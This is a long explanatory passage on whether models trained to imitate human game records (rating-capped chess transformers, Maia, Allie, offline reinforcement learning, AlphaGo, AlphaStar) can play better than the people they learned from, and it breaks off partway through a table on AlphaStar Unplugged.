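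The gains per move are a good guide to whether the moves improve but a poor one to how many extra games the improvement wins, because they can't simply be added up over a game. Adding 2.15 points for each of 38 moves would give 82 points, but a player rated 1450 expects to score only about 36% in total against Stockfish level 1. In support of their measure, the researchers cite the performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning that equates the total advantage of one policy over another with the sum of its advantages at each decision. The lemma requires the value of a move to reflect how the model itself would play on at temperature 1. Stockfish's estimates assume much better play than that, and a weak player often throws away an advantage soon after gaining it.

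The low temperature probably does more than prevent illegal moves, because the rule about five attempts protects the model best at high temperatures. If each attempt at temperature 1 had a one in twenty chance of being illegal, independently of the others, all five would fail about three times in ten million. At temperature 0.001, repeated attempts nearly always produce the same text, so retrying rarely helps.

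However, the experiment matches the theory less closely than it appears to, because the model writes its moves character by character and the temperature acts on each character. At a temperature near 0, the model therefore usually plays the most common move, but not always. Suppose that 30% of players push a pawn to d5, 25% play Nf6, 25% play Nc6, and the rest choose moves that start with other letters. The most common move is d5, but half of all the moves begin with N, so the model writes N and can no longer play d5.

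The theory also assumes that every demonstrator could face every situation, which is untrue beyond the opening. To address this, Zhang and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activity and found that positions with similar winning chances tend to lie close together, although the network wasn't trained to group them. Perhaps the network pools the moves players made in similar positions, which would allow a vote even in positions none of them had faced. The map doesn't prove this, because two positions with the same winning chances can require quite different moves. Stronger evidence is that the 1000 model picks better moves throughout whole games.

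### Why did the 1500 model not beat its players?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, and a vote removes the noise, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated player in the same way. Presumably 1500-rated players fall short mostly because they lack knowledge and calculation, which a vote among players who all lack them cannot supply.

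They tested this by measuring how varied the players' moves were. If players choose among L legal moves with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the normalised entropy of the position is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log L.

Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally popular. For the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5, the Lichess frequencies give 1.58/3.26, or 0.48. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each record, kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves (around 3,000 per record) and averaged the entropy over them. The average was highest under the rating cap of 1000 and lowest under the cap of 1500, as their explanation predicts.

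This is weak support. Three records would fall into the predicted order one time in six by chance, and almost any theory of chess skill predicts that stronger players agree more. The measure covers only positions that recur, so it leaves out most of the middlegame, where many games are decided. It also doesn't distinguish variety that helps a vote from variety that hurts it. The entropy is the same whether 40% of players choose the best move and 20% choose each of three mistakes, or 40% choose one mistake and 20% choose each of the other three moves, including the best one. A vote picks the best move only in the first case. A better test would compare how often the most common move is a good one under each cap.

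The diversity explanation also doesn't account for why all three models finished at around 1500, although the 1500 model had learned from much better players than the 1000 model. A simpler explanation is that a small network that isn't given the board position and trains for less than a day can't play much better than that, whoever it copies.

Other models of about the same size allow a comparison. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a text-only transformer, also with 50 million weights, whose training code Zhang and colleagues later adapted. Its training games had no cap on player ratings, and it too reached 1500. Aron Malmborg and Edwin Östlund, two students at the Swedish university KTH, trained a model of 52 million weights on 16 million games by people with an average rating of about 1650. *Chess-GPT*, by their supervisor Gouverneur, reports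 that it played at only about 1200 and that a version half the size was about 80 points weaker. Palmheden and Persson trained three transformers, two on unfiltered games and one only on games with ratings above 1800. All three reached between 1400 and 1500, and the filter improved play only marginally.

In the most extreme case, Frisoni and colleagues further trained ten copies of Karvonen's model, each on the games of a different grandmaster. The copies scored between 58% and 66% against Stockfish level 0, which is rated about 1320. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to ratings of roughly 1375 to 1430.

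| Text-only model | Players it learned from | Approximate rating reached |
|---|---|---|
| The 1000 model | Below 1000 | 1450 to 1500 |
| The 1300 model | Below 1300 | 1500 |
| The 1500 model | Below 1500 | 1500 |
| Karvonen | No cap | 1500 |
| Malmborg and Östlund | Average of about 1650 | 1200 |
| Palmheden and Persson | No cap, or only above 1800 | 1400 to 1500 |
| Frisoni and colleagues | Grandmasters, average of 2817 | 1375 to 1430 |

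The ratings in the table aren't all on the same scale. Frisoni and colleagues warn that no two of the studies they surveyed rated their models in the same way. Their own rule was stricter than most, since a single illegal move lost the game, which happened in 13% to 22% of games. When they restricted their five best copies to legal moves, the average score rose from 64% to 77%, which would correspond to a rating of about 1530. Even so, the demonstrators in the table differ by more than 1,800 points and the models by about 300, and differences between scales can hardly explain why the models are so much closer together.

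Gouverneur's description of the KTH model suggests that the limit comes from errors the model itself introduces. Its median loss per move was 11 centipawns, slightly better than the 16 of the humans it learned from, as expected from denoising. But it blundered on 14% of its moves, compared with 11% for the humans. A model that loses track of a piece makes errors that no player in the record would make, and following the players' majority choice cannot remove them.

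One result complicates this explanation. Frisoni and colleagues also trained the three capped models further on grandmaster games, and the higher the original cap, from 1000 to 1500, the stronger the models became. Those that started from Karvonen's uncapped model were clearly the best. So the quality of the games a network of this size first learns from does affect its later play. The models may also have trained for different lengths of time. Karvonen's model played at 1300 after a day and gained another 200 points over the next few days, so a model that trains for 6 to 12 hours may well have room to improve. The settings that Zhang and colleagues list also suggest that their models had room to improve. They planned to shrink the adjustments to the weights over 400,000 steps but stopped after 100,000, when the adjustments were still at almost nine tenths of their maximum size.

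The limits of small, briefly trained text models therefore explain the 1500 model's result at least as well as a lack of diversity does. Of the two, only those limits explain why models trained on grandmasters' games end up at about the same level as models trained on beginners' games. If the network is the limit, a larger one that is given the board position should exceed 1500 when trained on players capped at that rating, but it should not if the players are the limit. The 1000 model's success stands either way, and is if anything more impressive given the network's limits.

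### Clocks, uncertain ratings and calibration

Human players get tired and run short of time, and their ratings reflect the games they lost that way. A program plays as well at the end of a game as at the start. This surely helps the capped models, as it helped Dziwniel and Lu's network without a clock. But a program has this advantage at every temperature, so the advantage cannot explain why the models beat their caps only at low temperatures.

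Players' ratings are estimates. Some players rated 1000 are really better than that and have had a bad run, and they outnumber those who are really worse and have had a good run, because few players are that weak. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give a mean Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000, which implies a standard deviation of about 320 points if ratings follow a normal distribution. If the typical error in a rating is as large as 100 points, errors make up 100²/320², or about a tenth, of the variance. The average true strength of players rated 1000 is then about a tenth of the way from 1000 to the mean, or about 1050. Rating errors would therefore explain only about 50 of the 450 or more points by which the 1000 model was ahead.

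Calibration is a more serious concern. The capped models' ratings depend on Stockfish's, which depend on those of the Maia bots, which come from games on Lichess. An error anywhere in this chain would move all three models up or down together. Frisoni and colleagues report the Stockfish project's own estimates as 1468 for level 1, which is 84 points lower than the figure Zhang and colleagues used, and about 2204 for level 5, which is 62 points higher. Errors of that size would not erase the 1000 model's lead or the 1300 model's lead of about 200 points. But they could easily determine whether the 1500 model finished just above or just below its players, so its apparent failure is the least certain of the three results.

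All the opponents in the tests were also programs, and a rating against programs may not carry over to people. The network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated much higher against humans than against programs, which suggests that the capped models might do even better against people, though a grandmaster-level network may not be a good guide to play at 1500. A match between the 1000 model and people rated just under 1000 would remove the need to infer results against people from games against programs.

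### The Maia bots on Lichess

The Maia networks provide a second test without some of these handicaps. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each of the nine networks on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band. A Maia network receives the board and the last six moves by each side, then plays the legal move to which it gives the highest probability. It therefore never loses track of the pieces or makes an illegal move, and it chooses among whole moves instead of assembling one from likely characters.

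Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia bot plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compared playing the lowest Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues later turned this explanation into a theory.

The Lichess profiles of two of the three bots that play there support the claim. The maia1 bot was rated 1520 in bullet, the fastest of the common formats, and 1432 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. The maia5 bot was rated around 1700 in rapid games. But maia9, which learned from players rated in the 1900s, had a blitz rating of 1644 in one copy of its profile and 1686 in another. Lichess user mullerrj put its rating at 1728 in classical games, the slowest format.

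| Bot | Players it learned from | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100 to 1199 | 1432 | 1513 to 1530 | 1576 to 1582 |
| maia5 | 1500 to 1599 | – | 1694 to 1705 | 1637 |
| maia9 | 1900 to 1999 | 1644 to 1686 | – | 1728 |

maia1 is about 300 to 400 points above the band of players it learned from, maia5 is about 100 to 150 points above, and maia9 is about 200 to 300 points below. The players behind maia1 and maia9 are 800 points apart, but the bots are only 210 to 250 points apart in blitz and about 150 in classical games. The text models' ratings were also closer together than their players' ratings. Maia networks receive the board as input, so the text models' lack of a board cannot be the whole reason for the narrower gaps.

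A plausible explanation is that weak and strong players owe their ratings to different things. Many of an 1100-rated player's errors are lapses that most others in the band would avoid, so a committee voting on each move removes them. A 1900-rated player makes fewer lapses and wins more often by calculating several moves ahead. A Maia network doesn't search, so it can copy the result of such a calculation only where it has learned to recognise the pattern. The networks are also small and similar to one another, and those for the lowest and highest bands predict the same move in 65% of positions.

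Voting doesn't explain all of maia1's lead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out bullet games and every move made after either player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds, to keep panicked moves out of the training data. So maia1 imitates 1100-rated players when they are less rushed, while the players' ratings also reflect how they play when short of time. For the capped models, changing the temperature separates the effect of voting from such advantages. The Maia bots' Lichess ratings come from a single temperature setting, so they don't allow that comparison.

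Ratings from public play also have problems. People choose whether to challenge a bot, and Frisoni and colleagues point out that those who do may not be typical players. A bot that always plays its most likely move is predictable, so an opponent who finds a way to beat it may be able to repeat it. This might lower maia9's rating more than maia1's, if stronger opponents are better at exploiting predictability. But the effect would have to be large to hide a committee advantage at 1900 as big as the one at 1100.

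Zhang and colleagues expected that people with hopes or fears about superintelligence might cite their work, and described the effect as "just denoising of errors". Their measurements are consistent with that description. At its best setting, the 1000 model finds the engine's first choice in fewer than a third of positions, and it still loses more often than it wins against an opponent rated 1552. Players rated below 1000 often find the moves that improve the model's results, such as saving a pinned rook or declining a capture that loses the queen.

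## What more can be learned when the record says who was strong and who won?

In the earlier position, 55 of 100 players fall into a trap and 40 find the best move. At a low temperature, a model without ratings always falls into the trap. If ten of the 100 players are masters and nine of those ten find the best move, a model that receives the players' ratings can imitate the masters alone and find it nine times out of ten. Ratings add no new moves to the record, but they let the model follow strong players even when weaker players outnumber them.

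Game databases usually contain results as well as ratings. A model can use the results to learn which decisions led to wins, and even to combine one player's good opening with another's good finish.

### Asking for a stronger player

Maia's separate networks for each rating band are often inconsistent with one another. For example, the 1300 and 1500 networks may find the right move in a position where the 1400 network blunders. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts ratings into categories, learns a list of numbers (an embedding) for each, and uses them to adjust which features of the position the network combines. In a random sample of positions, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the requested rating in 27% of cases, compared with 1% for the separate networks.

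Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 in one category, so it treats a request for a 2700-rated player exactly like a request for a 2100-rated one. Maia-3 uses a continuous scale instead. It learns a weak embedding for a rating of 0 and a strong one for a rating of 5000, and it mixes them to represent a player rated k:

e(k) = γ·e(weak) + (1 − γ)·e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

The network represents a rating of 1000 as four parts weak embedding to one part strong embedding, and a rating of 2500 as an equal mixture of the two. Every game helps adjust both embeddings, so the network doesn't need many games at each exact rating. Monroe and colleagues also resampled the games so all skill levels appeared equally often in training.

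Someone could enter a rating of 4000 into the formula to try to get superhuman chess, but no person in the record has a rating that high, so training never tested how the network plays with that input. It might keep improving as it does between 1500 and 2500, level off, or play badly, and the training loss would be the same in each case. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers ratings from 600 to 2600. The model card for the smallest version, CSSLab's *Maia3 5M*, states that it is not intended for maximum playing strength and refers anyone who wants a strong engine to Leela Chess Zero, which uses the same architecture.

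The closest thing to a test is a model called Allie, which fails to reach even a rating within its training data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million Lichess blitz games in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie mixes two embeddings as Maia-3 does, but places them at 500 and 3000. The researchers tested four versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The last two columns show each version's performance rating against weak and strong opponents.

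| Version of Allie | Rating requested | How it chose moves | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The opponent's | Temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Commonest move | 2500 | Temperature near 0 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Fixed search | The opponent's | 50 simulations per move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | The opponent's | 50 simulations per move on average | 1196 | 2528 |

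When asked to play like a 2500-rated player and set to choose the most common move, Allie performed 240 points below that rating, which corresponds to scoring about 20% against such players. Its rating of 1799 against weak players is a rough estimate, because it implies a score of about 98%, and strength is hard to estimate from nearly perfect scores. Lowering the temperature this way helped only a little. The Maia network for the highest rating band also played well below the players in that band.

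Search closed the gap. Allie predicts the result of the game from each position, and it learned to do this only from the results of human games. The search tries likely moves, uses these predictions to compare the resulting positions, and spends more effort on promising lines. The adaptive version also searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. So the human record contained enough information for play at this level, but predicting moves in a single pass didn't fully use it.

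Even so, Allie with adaptive search only matched its strongest opponents. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues kept the search small because they wanted a humanlike partner, so 2528 may not be the highest rating that Allie's predictions could support.

### Is the strong move there all along?

A network set to imitate a weak player might blunder because it did not detect a threat, or because it detected the threat and predicted that a weak player would miss it. In the second case, the network has learned more than its weak play shows.

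Karvonen found early evidence of the second kind in 2024. His text-only model received no ratings, but its internal activity reflected how strong the players were, and an estimate of skill helps predict their next moves. He found the difference in activity between games by strong and weak players and added it to the model's activity during play. This raised the win rate by up to 2.6 times. The largest gain came in games that started with random moves, which presumably made the players look weak.

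Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined the question in much more detail with Maia-2. They collected over a million positions in which the model blunders at low requested ratings and finds the best move at higher ones. They also trained 172 simple classifiers on the network's internal activity, each to detect one feature of a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The classifiers averaged 96% accuracy, and a typical classifier's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across requested ratings. The network's internal activity therefore usually contains information about a threatened piece even when the network is about to let that piece be captured.

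The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns internal activity into a score for each move. At requested ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in positions not used in training. A final layer trained only on activity from the highest requested rating still found 80.0% of the best moves at low ratings, which suggests that the improvement drew on information already in the network and didn't depend on teaching the layer about weak play. In another test, without retraining, the researchers amplified internal features related to the position's theme, such as a threat. That raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

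Calling the strong moves "computed but withheld" would still overstate the result. The researchers trained a separate final layer for each kind of position, and a layer trained for one kind usually did worse than the original on others. They did not find a single version of the network that played better everywhere. They had also chosen the positions because the requested rating changed the move, and they trained the layers towards moves that Maia-2 already finds at its highest rating. The experiment shows that requesting a low rating hides ability that Maia-2 shows at high ratings, but not that the network has any ability beyond its highest setting. The 172 features also describe only the current board, not what might follow several moves later.

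Requesting a higher rating changes the processing that leads to a move. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a version of Maia-3 with eight layers of 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Litman removed each head's contribution in turn, at requested ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the heads that affected the score increased with every 100 rating points. The total increase was 0.88 of a layer for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and slightly over half a layer for similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

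The other results count against reading the greater depth as longer calculation. The depth also rose for quiet moves, and for blunders that became less likely as the rating rose. Solutions to puzzles with checkmate in three moves shifted no more than solutions to puzzles with checkmate in one. Litman's results are compatible with those of Jiao and colleagues if the requested rating leaves the basic information about the board intact and changes how later processing uses it, although the two studies used different networks.

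### Estimating who is reliable

Many records identify the people who made each decision without measuring how good they were. A learner can estimate their reliability if it assumes that good decisions follow a pattern and bad ones do not. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, applied this idea to language models that learn from labels supplied by crowdworkers. If each question has K possible labels, the method assumes that annotator i chooses label y with probability

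P(y | question, i) = βᵢ·P(y | question) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

P(y | question) on the right is the network's own prediction, which should approach the best answer during training. βᵢ is the annotator's expertise. When βᵢ is 1, the annotator's labels follow the network's prediction, and when it is 0, they are random guesses. Training adjusts the network and all the expertise values together to make the recorded labels as likely as possible.

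This changes how strongly each label influences the network. Take a question with four possible answers, where the network currently gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5. If the annotator's expertise is 0.9, the probability that the label reflects knowledge instead of a guess is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1/4) ≈ 0.95.

For an annotator with an expertise of 0.1, the probability is 0.18. A label's influence on the network is proportional to this probability, so the reliable annotator's label counts about five times as much. Each label also changes its annotator's estimated expertise, raising it if the network gives the label a probability above 1/K and lowering it if the probability is below 1/K.

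The researchers tested the method on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They built a difficult record from the labels of the 150 workers who agreed most often with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the method reached 92.4% accuracy, against 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%, against 84.9% for training on the majority vote. The method made almost no difference on a set of Reddit comments whose trained annotators were about equally reliable, as one would expect when there are no better annotators to favour.

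None of these results shows a model outperforming its best source. On the three tasks where the workers varied widely, the best of them agreed with the reference labels 94% to 100% of the time and the models scored lower, though the top score among thousands of workers is partly luck. Estimating expertise reduces the harm from weak sources, which can bring a learner closer to the best source but not beyond it.

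The method can also give high expertise to annotators who are consistent but wrong. In one simulation, each question had two possible answers, and two of the three annotators were wrong 90% of the time. Ordinary training of the largest model gave 26.3% accuracy, well below chance, while the expertise method gave 76.5%. The labels alone favour the wrong answers, because the two bad annotators nearly always follow the same wrong rule. Presumably the language model's earlier training had given it enough information about the subject to favour the third annotator. A chess network trained from scratch would lack that information, and could give high expertise to a majority who share a misconception.

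The same ambiguity appears in work on sequences of decisions. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) created six demonstrators by mixing good decisions from a well-trained program with bad ones from an early version of it. The share of good decisions ranged from 10% to 90%. Their method, LEOS-IL, learns to tell the two kinds apart by how often each demonstrator makes them, but it can separate them almost perfectly and still label the bad decisions as good. The researchers resolved this by having an expert check five decisions, and found that checking one would have been about as effective.

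After a first stage that separated good decisions from bad ones, the learner practised in the simulated environment, with the estimated quality of its decisions as a reward. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, it scored 6,085. Plain behavioural cloning scored 1,342, and an older method that also estimates expertise but learns only from records scored 1,428. Practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because a method that included practice but treated all the demonstrations as equally good scored 1,387.

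### Joining one player's opening to another's finish

Recorded results allow a different kind of improvement, without an expert demonstrator or new games. Suppose Anna and Boris each play 100 games against similar opponents. Anna's opening always leads to the same promising position, but she attacks too early and wins only 20 games. Boris's opening leads to a bad position in 80 games, and he wins 8 of them. In the other 20, his opponents make mistakes that let him reach Anna's promising position, where he castles before attacking and wins 18. Boris wins 26 games in total, so neither player is very good.

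An offline reinforcement learner can combine their strengths. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for making decision a in situation s and then continuing with the best decisions in the record. It repeatedly updates the estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← average of [r + max Q(s′, a′)] over the recorded cases of a in s.

Here r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation at the player's next turn, after the opponent's reply. The maximum covers only decisions a′ that someone in the record made in s′. In this example, a win is worth 1 at the end of the game and everything else is worth 0.

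The learner can work backwards from the results. In the promising position, Anna's attack has a value of 20/100 = 0.2 and Boris's castling has a value of 18/20 = 0.9. The position is worth 0.9 to a learner that castles. Anna's opening always reaches it, so the opening also has a value of 0.9, although Anna herself won only 20% of her games. Boris's opening has a value of

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

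The learner therefore plays Anna's opening and then castles like Boris, a way of combining games that researchers call stitching. If it meets similar opponents and plays as well as Boris after castling, it should win about 90% of its games.

Imitation can't do this at any temperature. At temperature 1, a copy of the two players wins 23% of its games, which is their average. In the promising position, 100 of the 120 recorded decisions are Anna's attack, so a copy that plays the most common move always attacks. It then wins 20% of its games with Anna's opening or 12% with Boris's. Stitching succeeds because it can choose a less common decision that has better results, whereas denoising works only if the good decision is also the most common one.

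### When nobody has tried the right move

The improvement depends on Boris having sometimes reached Anna's position. If his opponents had never slipped, the record would contain only Anna's attack in that position. Her opening would have a value of 0.2 and his 0.1, so the learner would play like Anna. Castling would be just as strong, but the learner could not discover that from the record.

In real chess, most positions after the opening are new, so a learner has to estimate a move's value from similar positions. This lets it stitch together parts of games that never share an exact position, but it also makes mistakes harder to detect.

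The restriction to recorded decisions helps keep the learner from choosing untried moves that it has overestimated. Suppose a position has 30 untried moves, all with a true value of 0.2, and the learner's estimates have independent errors of typically 0.1. The highest of the 30 estimates will average about 0.4. If the learner picks the move with the highest estimate, it will be choosing that move because of the error, and the update will pass the inflated value back to earlier positions. In self-play, the program would soon try the move, lose, and correct its estimate. A fixed record can't provide that correction, so offline methods usually stay close to the decisions in the record, whether they learn from chess games or from replays of StarCraft and Pokémon.

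Caution also makes a learner avoid good moves that nobody played. It can combine recorded decisions into a game better than any in the record, but it has no safe way to find out whether an untried move works.

### Why winners' moves can mislead

A simpler way to use results is to give them to the model as an extra input, like ratings, when it learns to predict moves. The user then always asks for a win. In the games of Anna and Boris, this does worse than ignoring the results. Of their 46 wins, 26 began with Boris's opening and 20 with Anna's, so the bad opening is the more common one among wins. In the promising position, the attack appears in 20 won games and castling in only 18. When asked for a win, a model that plays the most common move therefore chooses Boris's opening and Anna's attack, and wins 12% of its games.

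Bayes' rule explains why:

P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win).

A move can be common among the wins because it is effective or because many people play it. The win rate of an opening reflects how the people who chose it played afterward, not how well someone could play from there. The value update avoids both problems by comparing success rates and assuming the best recorded continuation.

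Luck can skew the model's choice even when two moves are equally popular. A risky gambit might win 30% of the time and lose 70%, while a solid move wins 20% and draws the rest. With half a point for a draw, the gambit scores 0.3 per game and the solid move 0.6. But 60% of the wins come from the gambit, so a model asked for a win will favor it. Those wins may have happened because opponents missed the refutation, and asking the model for a win does not affect whether the next opponent finds it.

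Learning values does not remove luck altogether. If a move appears only once in the record, in a game its player happened to win, a plain average gives it a value of 1. A poor move can also look good because strong players won after playing it, as may have happened with the bishop move after 2.Qh5. Ratings help here because a learner can compare players of similar strength. Allie uses both ratings and results, and its predictions of who will win are about as accurate as those based on Stockfish's evaluations, sometimes more so. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because Allie has the players' ratings and Stockfish does not. But part of Allie's prediction is then about the players rather than the position.

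### Methods that need new trials

Some of the strongest claims of exceeding an expert concern programs that start with demonstrations and then practise. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well a program can perform by imitation without a reward or other corrective signal. Denoising can take a program past that limit, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

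The program DIIQN starts from a record of the situations an expert passed through, without the expert's actions. It infers the missing actions by trying its own, and it also receives rewards from the environment. When it estimates that it can do better than the expert, it relies more on its own experience. It scored up to 130% higher than a standard reinforcement learner without demonstrations. That figure measures how much the demonstrations helped rather than how far the program exceeded the expert.

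In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that learners trained with their method, ILDE, outperformed experts in Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the true score. ILDE rewards the learner for resembling the expert, for visiting unfamiliar situations, and for reaching situations that a model of the demonstrations predicts badly. The last two rewards push the learner beyond the expert's habits. They may work well in Atari because a player who survives longer usually meets new situations and scores more points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding curiosity can lead a learner towards a goal that the demonstrations do not imply.

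| Method | What the record supplies | Practice during training |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | Moves, ratings and results | None |
| Allie with search | Moves, ratings, results and thinking times | None, but it examines future positions while playing |
| REALM | Labels and who gave them | None |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Decisions and results | None |
| LEOS-IL | Decisions and who made them, plus a few expert checks | Yes, with estimated quality as the reward |
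| ILDE | An expert's decisions | Yes, with rewards for resemblance and exploration |
| DIIQN | Situations an expert passed through | Yes, with the true reward |

Practice can reveal what happens after a decision that no demonstrator made, so the success of the last three methods is not evidence that the record alone could have produced the same improvement. Allie is a less obvious case because it learns only from human games, but its search uses the rules of chess to generate positions that may not appear in any of them. This works because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. It would be much harder where a learner could only guess the consequences of a decision.

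## How far has imitation of human records gone in Go, StarCraft and other games?

In Go, StarCraft and mahjong, researchers have mostly trained programs to imitate human play first and then trained them further. Several compared a program's skill before and after the further training, which helps show how far human records alone can take it. In StarCraft, the program trained only by imitation was far weaker than the best players it had learned from, and no published result in these games shows imitation alone producing a program stronger than the best players it learned from.

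### Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2015 became the first to beat a professional on a full-sized Go board, started with a network trained to imitate human moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained this network on 30 million positions from games played by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, on the KGS Go server. It predicted the human move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

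Silver and colleagues then improved a copy of the imitation network by self-play. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the imitator and, without using search, 85% against Pachi, a search program ranked 2 dan. By the Elo formula, these results put the copy at least 240 points ahead of the imitator and about 300 ahead of Pachi, so the imitator was at most about 60 points stronger than Pachi. Silver and colleagues equate one dan with about 230 points, which puts the imitator at roughly 2 dan, well below the players it copied.

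However, both networks sampled their moves at temperature 1 in their match, so the imitator could not benefit from denoising. Self-play may have partly just strengthened the preference for moves that the imitator already rated highly, which a lower temperature would have done to some extent without further training. In the full program, which also used search, the imitator was a better source of candidate moves than the improved copy. The researchers presume that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

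Records of human games were less useful for learning to predict who was winning. A network trained to predict the results of the KGS games had a mean squared error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Training on one position from each of 30 million self-play games reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

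AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games and gave it a similar search.

| | Human-trained network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

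The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-play network was also better at predicting which professional would win, although it had not trained on any human games. During training it discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it later preferred previously unknown variations. When a program finds a better move than the professional played, a move-prediction test counts it as an error, so at this level the test is a poor guide to strength.

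AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that used the same learning method but started from human games. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the match does not prove that starting from human games made it weaker.

More recent Go imitators aim to play like people. KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, has a separate network that predicts human moves. According to the release announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can ask it for the moves of a player of a chosen rank, or of professionals in any year back to 1800. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using it in teaching tools to pick out mistakes that a slightly stronger player would avoid. Hsueh and Ikeda studied how to turn its probabilities into moves and found that a setting between sampling and always choosing the most likely move comes closest to the intended strength. Presumably sampling plays too weakly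 for the requested rank and always choosing the most likely move plays too strongly, as one would expect if the network adds some errors of its own and favouring likelier moves removes many of the players' errors.

The moves of the very best players are harder to imitate without search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined the chess imitator Maia-3 with evaluations from Stockfish to predict the moves of strong players on Lichess. For players rated 2500 to 2800, the combination reduced the prediction loss by less than 1%. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, it reduced the loss by 18.5% and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson trained on the same data with and without the engine's evaluations and found that they accounted for most of the gain for the strongest players. The same pattern appeared in Go. Elite players evidently avoid some tempting moves by calculating, and a network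 that doesn't search often fails to predict when they will.

Carlson also found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the data for ratings above 3000. A model trained on those games without filtering would mostly imitate machines, so it could outplay people without exceeding the skill of the players it learned from.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019.

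In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating above 3500, the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6200. At this stage, AlphaStar had learned only by imitation. Playing anonymously on the official server, it earned ratings of 3947, 3607 and 3544 with the game's three races. Its average rating of 3699 was higher than that of 84% of players.

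If the program was better than 84% of players and the players it learned from were the top 22%, it was stronger than only about a quarter of them. It was even further behind the players whose wins it was trained on last. By the rating formula that DeepMind obtained from the game's publisher, the program would beat a 6200-rated player in fewer than one game in 10,000, even with its best race. The ratings are based on only 30 games per race, and limits on the program's speed may have weakened its play, but neither is likely to explain a gap of more than 2,000 points.

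The final version had trained for 44 days in a league of programs that played one another. Its ratings were 6275, 6048 and 5835, above 99.8% of players. Human games remained important throughout. The program received a penalty for departing from the imitator's probabilities, and in some games a reward for following a strategy from a human game. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of the human record contributed:

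| Training | Elo in the smaller experiment |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games | 1540 |

On this scale, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent rates 418. Learning from scratch did much worse than imitation in StarCraft, whereas in Go it overtook a program trained on human games within a day. A new StarCraft strategy pays off only after thousands of suitable actions, and a beginner experimenting at random almost never produces such a sequence. Records of human play supplied strategies that the program could improve.

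*AlphaStar* learned from recorded human games before it began to practice. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a program could gain from the recorded games alone. It compared imitation with offline reinforcement learning, using 1.4 million games by players from the same top 22%, or more than 30 years of play.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1380 |
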